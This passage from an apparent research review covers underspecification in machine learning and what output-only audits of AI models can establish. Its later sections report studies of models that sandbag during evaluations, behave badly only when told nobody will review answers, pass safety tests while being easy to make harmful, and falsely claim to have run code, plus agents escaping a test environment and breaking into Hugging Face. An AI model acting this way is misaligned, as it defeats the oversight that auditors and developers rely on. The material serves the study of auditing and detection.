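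The overlap also fits the calculation for a single training step. If harmful and harmless prompts produce hidden states in the same directions, most of the inner products between those states will be nonzero. Fine-tuning on harmless data will then usually also change the answers to harmful requests. Two models that refuse the same requests before fine-tuning may change by different amounts.

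## Do models that match on test data come apart on new inputs?

Models with nearly equal test scores often behave differently on new kinds of input, sometimes dramatically so. As the first section explained, this can happen only if the models don't agree on every possible input. Most studies have compared only behaviour, but a few have found internal differences on ordinary data that help predict what a model will do on new data. Larger and more heavily pretrained models tend to agree more, with some exceptions.

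### Two cues that always agree

Suppose a classifier must tell cows from camels, and in the training photographs every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Let s be 1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's, and let g be 1 for grass and −1 for sand. The classifier computes the score a·s + b·g, where a and b are weights, and assigns "cow" the probability 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

Since s equals g in every training photograph, the loss depends only on the sum a + b. Gradient descent therefore changes a and b by the same amount at each step, so a − b, the score for a cow on sand, keeps its starting value. The table shows three classifiers that start with a + b = 0 and train until a + b = 4.

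| Starting weights (a, b) | Final weights | "Cow" for a cow on grass | "Cow" for a cow on sand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, −1) | (3, 1) | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| (0, 0) | (2, 2) | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| (−1, 1) | (1, 3) | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The three classifiers give identical probabilities for all training photographs, and for any test photograph in which the cues agree. Their answers for a cow on sand depend entirely on the starting weights, because the direction in which the cues disagree is one of the unobserved input directions that Braun and colleagues describe. Weight decay would shrink a − b towards 0 and make the classifiers more alike, but their answers for a cow on sand would then be no better than a guess.

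Comparing hidden states on ordinary photographs might not reveal the difference either. If one network's hidden state encodes only the shape and another's encodes only the background, the two states can be equal whenever those cues agree. A researcher would have to inspect the weights, alter the photographs, or check which parts of the image affect the hidden state.

Cues in real data rarely coincide perfectly, but a few exceptions hardly affect the test score. If one photograph in a thousand is an exception, a classifier that uses only the background loses 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

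### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The paper distinguishes this from cases where a model scores best by using the wrong cue. For example, one skin cancer classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks may reflect information that isn't elsewhere in the image, in which case the best-scoring model would have to use them. In an underspecified problem, a model that uses the right cue could score just as well as one that doesn't, but nothing in the training procedure selects it.

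Their simplest example is an epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of D days. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. But infections peak at 30% of the population with the ten-day period and at 4.5% with the two-day period.

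Genetic risk scores are a real example of the two-cue problem, because many genetic variants nearly always occur together. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure, each using a different selection of variants from clusters that occur together. The models did about equally well on new British participants, who resembled the training data, but their performance varied much more on participants the study labels "non-British". The correlation between the models' ranks in the two groups was only 0.135.

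They also trained neural networks repeatedly, changing only the random seed. Fifty ResNet-50 models averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The standard deviation depended on how the photographs were altered, and was only 0.3 points when the team changed the brightness.

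The team also trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to identify which noun a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. The team then measured how much a pronoun's gender affected whether each model linked it to an occupation, in sentences where the wording alone determines the answer. The correlation between this effect and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar values, so the seed mattered in pretraining as well as in fine-tuning.

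### A hundred copies of BERT

In the best-known example, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of one pretrained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

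In the training data, a sentence tends to follow from another if the two share most of their words, so word overlap is a useful shortcut. The team tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs, including many where such shortcuts fail. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. On swaps like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy varied widely in only one of the six main categories of HANS, in which the second sentence rearranges words from the first and doesn't follow from it.

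McCoy and colleagues compared only behaviour, as D'Amour and colleagues did for their neural networks. Both groups' models matched in accuracy but not in outputs. Pairs of BERT copies gave the same label to 93.1% of ordinary examples on average, and two ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 16.0% of ordinary photographs. Comparing outputs more closely on ordinary data might therefore have given some warning that the models would differ on new inputs. Mutlu's digit networks also matched in accuracy but not in outputs, though that study didn't test them under distribution shift.

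### Looking for the difference inside

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) later examined the same 100 BERT copies in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They mixed the weights of two copies in varying proportions and measured the loss on ordinary test data. The loss stayed low if both copies relied on word overlap or if neither did, but it rose at intermediate mixtures if only one did. They used these results to sort the copies into two clusters. A copy's position relative to the clusters predicted its accuracy on the misleading word-overlap pairs much better than a common measure, the sharpness of its loss minimum. The clusters also differed in ordinary test performance, so ordinary test results were also a possible warning.

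*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) compared the hidden states of the ten copies that did best on those HANS pairs and the ten that did worst. The researchers ran ordinary sentences through the early layers of one copy and the remaining layers of another. Accuracy hardly fell when both copies came from the same group, but it fell significantly when they came from different groups and the switch was in the last quarter of the layers. The two groups therefore had different late hidden states on ordinary sentences. But the researchers already knew which copies had failed on HANS, and didn't test whether the hidden states alone could have identified them.

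*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) studied hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks where several rules gave perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs. Attention patterns on those inputs predicted which rule each model would follow on new ones. This is the most direct evidence that an internal difference can predict a later difference in behaviour, though only for simple tasks. When the researchers disabled parts of the models, they found that some of the patterns suppressed the rule they predicted, so a pattern can predict a rule without causing the model to follow it.

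Results for image classifiers are harder to interpret. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained networks on ten classes of images and measured how many directions each class's last hidden states varied in, giving more weight to images that matter for separating the classes. They then trained a new linear classifier on each network's hidden states to recognize other classes. The new classifiers did better on networks whose states varied in more directions, while accuracy on the original classes only weakly predicted how well they did. This shows which hidden states are useful for new tasks, but not how the original classifier behaves on unusual inputs.

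The team also applied two such measures to published ImageNet models that come with an older and a newer set of weights. Across 14 architectures and nine new datasets, choosing weights by these measures gave the better set in 73% of comparisons. Choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy, which were always the newer ones, was right only 37% of the time across all 20 architectures. But the measures favoured the older weights in 13 of the 14 architectures, and always choosing the older weights would have been right in 67% of the comparisons for those 14, so the measures added little to that rule.

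Chou and colleagues found that ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of accuracy on corrupted images of the original classes. Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, report that geometry does predict accuracy on such images. The two results don't directly conflict, because Hazratian and Zia used different measures, based on which hidden states are neighbours.

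### Does the effect persist in newer language models?

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports a similar effect in a speech recognition model with billions of parameters. The researchers fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, which connects a speech encoder to a language model, with six random seeds. All the runs began with identical weights, so the seed could affect little besides the order of the data and which units dropout randomly switched off during training. The runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on new recordings similar to the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The run with the lowest error rate on the similar recordings had the highest on Common Voice.

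The effect also appeared in an 8-billion-parameter version, where three runs differed by 0.06 points on familiar recordings and 2.66 on Common Voice. Most of the variation between seeds remained when the team turned off dropout in the smaller model, which suggests that data order was the main cause. The team didn't compare the runs' hidden states, so the study doesn't show what differed inside the models.

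Random seeds can also determine whether a language model acquires a skill at all. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that models of the same size can split on some tasks into a group that succeeds and a group that fails.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for an internal cause in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some small models never learned this, while others learned it abruptly, just as they developed attention patterns for copying. When the team inserted the new attention patterns into the last checkpoint before the change, the model recovered most of the missing performance.

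This experiment shows that an internal difference caused a difference in behaviour. But the two models were successive checkpoints from one training run, and the team didn't select them for equal performance on ordinary text. The repeated sequences also weren't designed to test distribution shift.

### Do larger and pretrained models agree more?

D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger image classifier pretrained on far more images. They compared it with ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, a set of images of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

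| Model | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, ObjectNet | Disagreement between copies, ImageNet | Disagreement between copies, ObjectNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 25.9% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| BiT | 86.2% | 52.0% | 6.4% | 25.3% |

BiT's copies disagreed about half as often as ResNet-50's on ObjectNet, partly because BiT is more accurate, which leaves less room for disagreement. But disagreement divided by the error rate was also lower for BiT, at 0.53 compared with 0.69 for ResNet-50. On ordinary photographs the ratios were 0.46 for BiT and 0.66 for ResNet-50, so most of the extra disagreement on ObjectNet came with the extra errors.

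All the BiT copies started from the same pretrained weights, while each ResNet-50 trained from scratch, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of a shared starting point. BiT's accuracy also varied more between copies than ResNet-50's on some tests, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points versus 0.2 on ObjectNet and 1.9 versus 0.8 on low-contrast images.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared Pythia models that were pretrained separately. Late in training, the KL divergence between the predictions of models with different seeds fell faster for larger models, while the smallest models ended about as far apart as they began. Even when models agreed more overall, their predictions could end further apart than before training in places where the next word was rare. The study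 used ordinary text and a grammar test, and did not deliberately shift the inputs. But text on an unfamiliar subject probably contains more rare words, so average agreement on ordinary text may overstate how well the models would agree on such text.

Larger models can also vary more between fine-tuning runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports results from fine-tuning BERT-base and the larger BERT-large 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. Even without a distribution shift, the standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large.

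Making training data more varied may help more than adding more of it. When Ginjala and colleagues increased their training set from 460 to 960 hours and included more difficult recordings, the seed had less effect on most measures. Going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings had increased the variation between seeds, as had training for three passes instead of one. As the cow example suggests, this may be because varied data is more likely to include cases where two cues disagree. However, the team's attempt to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity was inconclusive.

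## What can an audit of outputs alone establish?

An audit of outputs alone can establish how a model responds to the tested inputs when its weights and hidden states are left unaltered. That is often enough, because models cause harm mainly through their outputs. It is not enough when other people can change the model, or when the tests miss the situations in which it behaves badly. Training the model or examining its hidden states can then reveal more, but the existing methods raise false alarms, miss some problems or work only under favourable conditions.

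### What a passed test shows

Suppose an auditor randomly samples 10,000 prompts from a model's users and finds no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers were 0.03%, the chance of finding none would be 0.9997 to the power of 10,000, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.03%. But if the model answers ten million prompts a day, a rate just below 0.03% would still mean almost 3,000 harmful answers a day.

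This reasoning applies only to prompts like those in the sample. When auditors write or select the prompts themselves, as they often do, a clean result sets no such limit for other prompts. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a system's other responses without further assumptions. A single answer per prompt is also weak evidence of how likely the model is to answer differently. For example, a model that complies with a harmful request 10% of the time will pass a single-try test 90% of the time.

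### The case for testing only outputs

If two models give the same probabilities for every input and nobody changes either of them, their users get the same answers equally often. A hidden difference can't make one model more harmful than the other, unless something else depends on the hidden states, such as a probe that a developer uses to monitor the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, which lets the auditor submit inputs and see outputs. This access provides direct evidence about the system being audited, and the same tests work on models with completely different internals. An auditor can also easily query the system many times, and the paper argues that the answers are sure to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That last claim holds only if the auditor queries the same model that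 users get and the model behaves the same way when it is being tested.

Whether outputs are enough also depends on what the auditor wants to know. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits by training small networks as auditors. They varied the networks' size, how much of the audited model the networks could access and how many queries they could make.

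In one task, the auditing network had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes. Access to hidden layers reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditing network was reasonably large. The gap is a property of the outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate two averages.

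In another task, the developer sometimes returned the classifier's answer to a different input, and the auditing network had to detect this. Goyal and colleagues measured success by the AUROC, here the probability that the network gives a manipulated response a higher suspicion score than an honest one. With only the yes-or-no answers, the network did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.50. When it could also see the classifier's raw score and all its hidden layers, the AUROC rose to roughly 0.69 on average. Access to hidden layers therefore helps when the auditor can't trust the reported outputs, although 0.69 is still far from reliable.

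### When outputs stop being enough

Anyone who downloads a model with open weights can fine-tune or steer it. Some companies also let customers fine-tune models hosted on the company's servers. An audit of the original model's outputs doesn't cover these altered versions. Two models that pass the same audit can respond differently to the same training, because a training step's side effects depend on the hidden states. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training.

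Tests can also miss the relevant inputs even if nobody changes the model. The hundred BERT copies with nearly equal scores on ordinary sentences differed greatly on sentences with rearranged words. An auditor who tested only ordinary sentences would have had no reason to prefer any of them. If a modern language model can recognize an evaluation, its answers there may also not represent its answers elsewhere.

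### Three models that passed the same tests

Models can pass the same tests but respond differently to further training. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (June 2026), a Stanford-led team, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, trained three small language models to match their safe originals in ordinary use but be easier to make harmful through further training. The table compares each original with its matched version. The training columns show how many steps of harmful fine-tuning the model needed before it complied with at least 80% of harmful test requests, averaged over three runs.

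| Original model | Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, matched | Training steps, original | Training steps, matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 0% | 10 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 0% | 17 | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 13% | 5% | 25 | 5 |

On direct requests, the matched models were at least as safe as the originals. They also answered harmless questions about as often, with differences of at most four percentage points. Yet they all reached the 80% threshold by the first check, after five training steps. They also reached it faster than the originals when the harmful training data came from a source the team hadn't used to build them.

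Jiang and colleagues also trained a probe on the original model's hidden states to tell refusals from compliant answers, then applied it unchanged to the matched model. It separated the two kinds of answer almost perfectly in both models, and the gap between its average scores for them differed by at most 0.002 between the original and matched model. The probe correctly identified the matched models' refusals, but it did not measure how easily those answers would change, which the auditor also needed to know.

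The matched models weren't shown to be output-equivalent to the originals. On prompts designed to get around refusals, the matched Llama model complied more often than its original, and the matched Gemma model complied less often. The outputs therefore differed, but not in a consistent way that could serve as a warning sign. An auditor who compared full output probabilities on many prompts might have noticed a difference, but that alone wouldn't show which model was easier to turn harmful.

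For open-weight models, the originals' results matter almost as much as the difference. The safest-looking original, Gemma, needed only 10 steps on average, and no original needed more than 25. The originals' refusals were good evidence about the current weights but gave little protection against further training. A developer who wants to show that an open model is safe therefore needs evidence about how it behaves after someone changes it, even if it has no unusual hidden weakness.

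Jiang and colleagues tested five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to see whether similar cases occur in practice. Four had safety training, and the fifth was a de-aligned model for comparison. None of the four showed a large gap between its ordinary behaviour and its behaviour under intervention. The clearest sign of a gap was in Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 16 of 60 harmful requests when the team steered it towards compliance and with 8 when they used a random vector of the same length.

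Jiang and colleagues call their result an existence proof and don't claim that ordinary training produces such models. Their survey is also weak evidence about how common such models are. It found no clear case among four models, but even a random sample of that size could plausibly include none if almost half of all released models had the weakness.

### Using training as a test

Models with the same outputs can respond differently to training, so auditors can use training as a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried this on models that sandbag, meaning they hide an ability during evaluations. One team from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. Another team had to identify which models were sandbagging without knowing how the first team had made them.

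The second team used the models' answers, various prompts and probes, and classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly labeled all three harmless ones as sandbagging. When it could also train the models, it got two right. Training on a single correct example from the evaluation brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model, but it also improved some of the harmless ones, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

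Such false alarms matter less if the auditor only wants to know what a model can do, because the score after training is the useful result whether or not the model was hiding the ability before. The experiment was also small, with ten models across two games and one team of auditors. The models had learned to underperform through direct training, and Taylor and colleagues say that models that decide to sandbag through reasoning might be easier or harder to catch.

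A more recent method looks for hidden behaviour instead of hidden ability. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a model should need less training to show a behaviour openly if it already behaves that way in some situations. Full fine-tuning can teach the behaviour to almost any model, which hides this difference, so they updated only a random share of the trainable parameters. They trained on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, for 100 steps in most experiments, and compared the result with that of another model or with the same model's response to training on unrelated behaviours.

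The most controlled test used five versions of Qwen3-8B made to behave badly only when the system prompt suggests that nobody will review the answers. For example, one ignores flaws in the user's reasoning, and another leaves out obvious risks. Each had a control model that always behaves well. Ten kinds of prompt-based test, each with 100 answers per model, did not distinguish the two groups.

When the team trained 5% of the parameters, the model with the hidden behaviour learned faster than its control to show that behaviour openly in all five pairs, even though the training examples didn't include the system prompt that normally triggers it. For most behaviours, the difference was largest when the team trained 3% to 10% of the parameters.

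An auditor usually has no such control model, so Kane and colleagues also trained each of the five models on all five behaviours to see whether it would learn its own most easily. At 5% of the parameters, four of them did. The fifth, which leaves tasks unfinished, struggled to learn even its own behaviour. The team suspects that the format of the task was the cause, since it involved working through a list instead of writing prose.

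They then moved to models they hadn't made themselves:

- Seven models came from AuditBench, a collection of models trained to have a hidden behaviour and not to confess it. The training examples were only related to each hidden behaviour. For a model sceptical of AI legislation, they argued for releasing advanced AI quickly. The method separated all seven from the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly at 10% to 20% of the parameters.
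- Gemma3-27b-it sometimes expresses apparent distress in long conversations. It learned to do so openly from fewer parameters than two similar-sized models without this tendency.
- Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. With 5% of the parameters trained, it reached 0.64 of the score it got from full training. For angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an earlier large search had not found in this model, the figure was 0.00.

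The last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model might learn to falsely claim it ran code more easily than it learns to recommend hard drugs, even if it had never done either. A false claim about running code resembles an ordinary helpful answer, while safety training probably directly discourages recommending hard drugs. The five pairs of Qwen3-8B models avoid this problem because each model and its control learn the same behaviour.

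The best share of parameters also varies. For the model that leaves tasks unfinished, it was 10% to 50%. In one comparison, it took 15% to 25% of the parameters for Gemma to show about as much distress as after full training, but in another, 5% was enough. An auditor can try several shares, but then needs a rule for which differences count.

Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often the method raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour, and they haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. The auditor must already suspect a behaviour to write the examples. If the method finds the behaviour, the auditor still doesn't know which situations trigger it.

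### Comparing hidden states before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who has both a fine-tuned model and an earlier version can compare their hidden states to find out what the fine-tuning was about, even without a prior suspicion. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this for 33 narrowly fine-tuned models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Researchers had trained twenty of the models on false facts, six to give bad advice, six to withhold a secret word in a guessing game, and one on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats.

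The team ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original's middle-layer hidden state from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over all the texts. They used existing tools to turn each average into a list of related words, and also used it as a steering vector. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and steering made the model answer a request for a joke with text about baking cakes.

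An AI agent based on GPT-5 received these hidden-state results and could ask both models five questions. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the hidden-state results did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent got the details mostly right for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%. The first agent recognized the preference for cats from the hidden-state results alone.

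These traces probably arise because all the fine-tuning examples share a subject. The model can lower its loss by always representing that subject, even when the text is about something else. In three fine-tuned models, the team replaced the hidden state's component along the difference direction with the original model's. All three got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

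If this explanation is right, more varied training data should weaken the traces, and it did. Adding unrelated text equal to a tenth of the fine-tuning data weakened them considerably. With equal amounts of unrelated text and fine-tuning data, the agent's average grade never rose above the level for naming the general subject. The kind of broad fine-tuning that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. So a comparison that finds nothing is weak evidence that the fine-tuning was harmless, especially if the developer used varied data.

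Researchers often test auditing methods on narrowly fine-tuned models because they know what those models have learned. Minder and colleagues also warn that if such models carry unusually strong traces, a method that works on them may fail on a model that acquired the same behaviour during ordinary training. The tests on Gemma's distress and Qwen's false claims are valuable because nobody had trained those behaviours into the models for the experiment.

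### Why a probe or a steering vector doesn't settle the matter

A probe can show that some information is easy to extract from a hidden state, but not that the model uses it. As the fiction example showed, a probe can find the information in one model but not in another with the same outputs.

A probe that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to the user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the hidden states whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adapt than any number of sample answers. The reasoning is sound, but real models will rarely meet the condition, because different prompts almost certainly produce different hidden states and some classifier could probably tell them apart. An auditor whose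 probe finds nothing learns only that that probe could not distinguish them.

Probes can also learn something other than what the auditor intended. In their third task, Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Hidden states improved detection of the kind of lie used for training. Without them, the average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts. With the hidden states of one late layer, it was 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000.

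But with full access and all the data, the average fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new kinds. In one new setting, models under pressure chose a different answer from their usual one, and the probes for Llama and Mistral did about as well as guessing. Training on more transcripts slightly lowered the average on new lies. All the lies in the training data came from models instructed to deceive, so the probes may partly have learned to recognize signs of that instruction. Taylor and colleagues' probes had a related problem. They correctly flagged one sandbagging model but also reacted to harmless habits, such as double negatives, that the other team had trained into some models.

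Steering can show that an altered hidden state leads to harmful behaviour. But ordinary prompts may never produce a similar state, and the steering vector may work through parts of the network that ordinary inputs don't activate. A successful vector is therefore weak evidence that users will see the behaviour. A successful vector matters more for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can steer it. If steering fails, the failure rules out only the vectors and strengths the auditor tried, since very different vectors can have the same effect.

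### What access do auditors get?

An auditor who can only prompt a model and read its replies can't run any of these tests. Probes and steering require access to hidden states, the training tests require a way to fine-tune the model, and the comparison of hidden states also requires an earlier version of the model. Casper and colleagues use "white-box access" to mean unrestricted access to weights and hidden states, including the ability to fine-tune. They distinguish it from access to training data, documentation and internal test results, which can help an auditor decide where to look.

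Their main argument is that white-box access lets an auditor do everything black-box access allows, and much more. An auditor can use the model's gradients to search for failures more efficiently, or fine-tune the model to look for dormant abilities. If a problem turns up, its location inside the network may suggest how to fix it. They also argue that developers who know the tests can correct the model's answers on those tests without fixing the underlying fault.

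The argument is convincing for finding problems but weaker for proving that there are none. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet analyse a large model thoroughly enough to prove this. Goyal and colleagues found that hidden layers hardly helped to measure fairness, which also suggests that the need for access depends on the question. Casper and colleagues' recommendation that auditors state what access they had seems right in either case.

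Companies have reasons to refuse auditors access to a model's internals, including trade secrets and the risk that the weights leak. To reduce that risk, Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their analyses through an interface that doesn't reveal the weights, or in a secure room at the company. They also propose confidentiality contracts like those that bind financial auditors.

Two proposals from January 2026 would give auditors more access when the stakes are higher. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* sets out three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. It suggests the highest level when a model is much more capable than earlier ones or when the decision to release it depends on the evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. At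 the higher levels, auditors accept fewer claims without checking them and try to rule out deception as well as honest error.

In practice, auditors can have much less access. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

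Some laws now require or allow audits. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, requires developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 if their annual revenue is above $500 million. No earlier US state AI law required this, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's website.

The auditor must get access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer must publish. The developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The audit clause doesn't mention weights, hidden states or fine-tuning. An auditor could argue that a particular check requires them, but this would be difficult because of the audit's limited purpose. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human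 Rights, explains that the audit checks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, and doesn't evaluate the model's abilities or whether the safeguards are adequate. A developer whose framework relies entirely on behavioural tests could therefore pass without anyone examining the model's internals.

European rules allow much more access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission request a general-purpose model's weights and source code when it evaluates the model. The Commission can also ask to inspect and modify the system's state while the model runs, which should cover both probes and steering. The request may include every level of access the company's own employees have, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

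These rules have applied since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's page on the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They require the access to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission can't routinely demand weights. They don't set a schedule of regular audits like the one in Illinois, so the Commission decides when to look inside a model.
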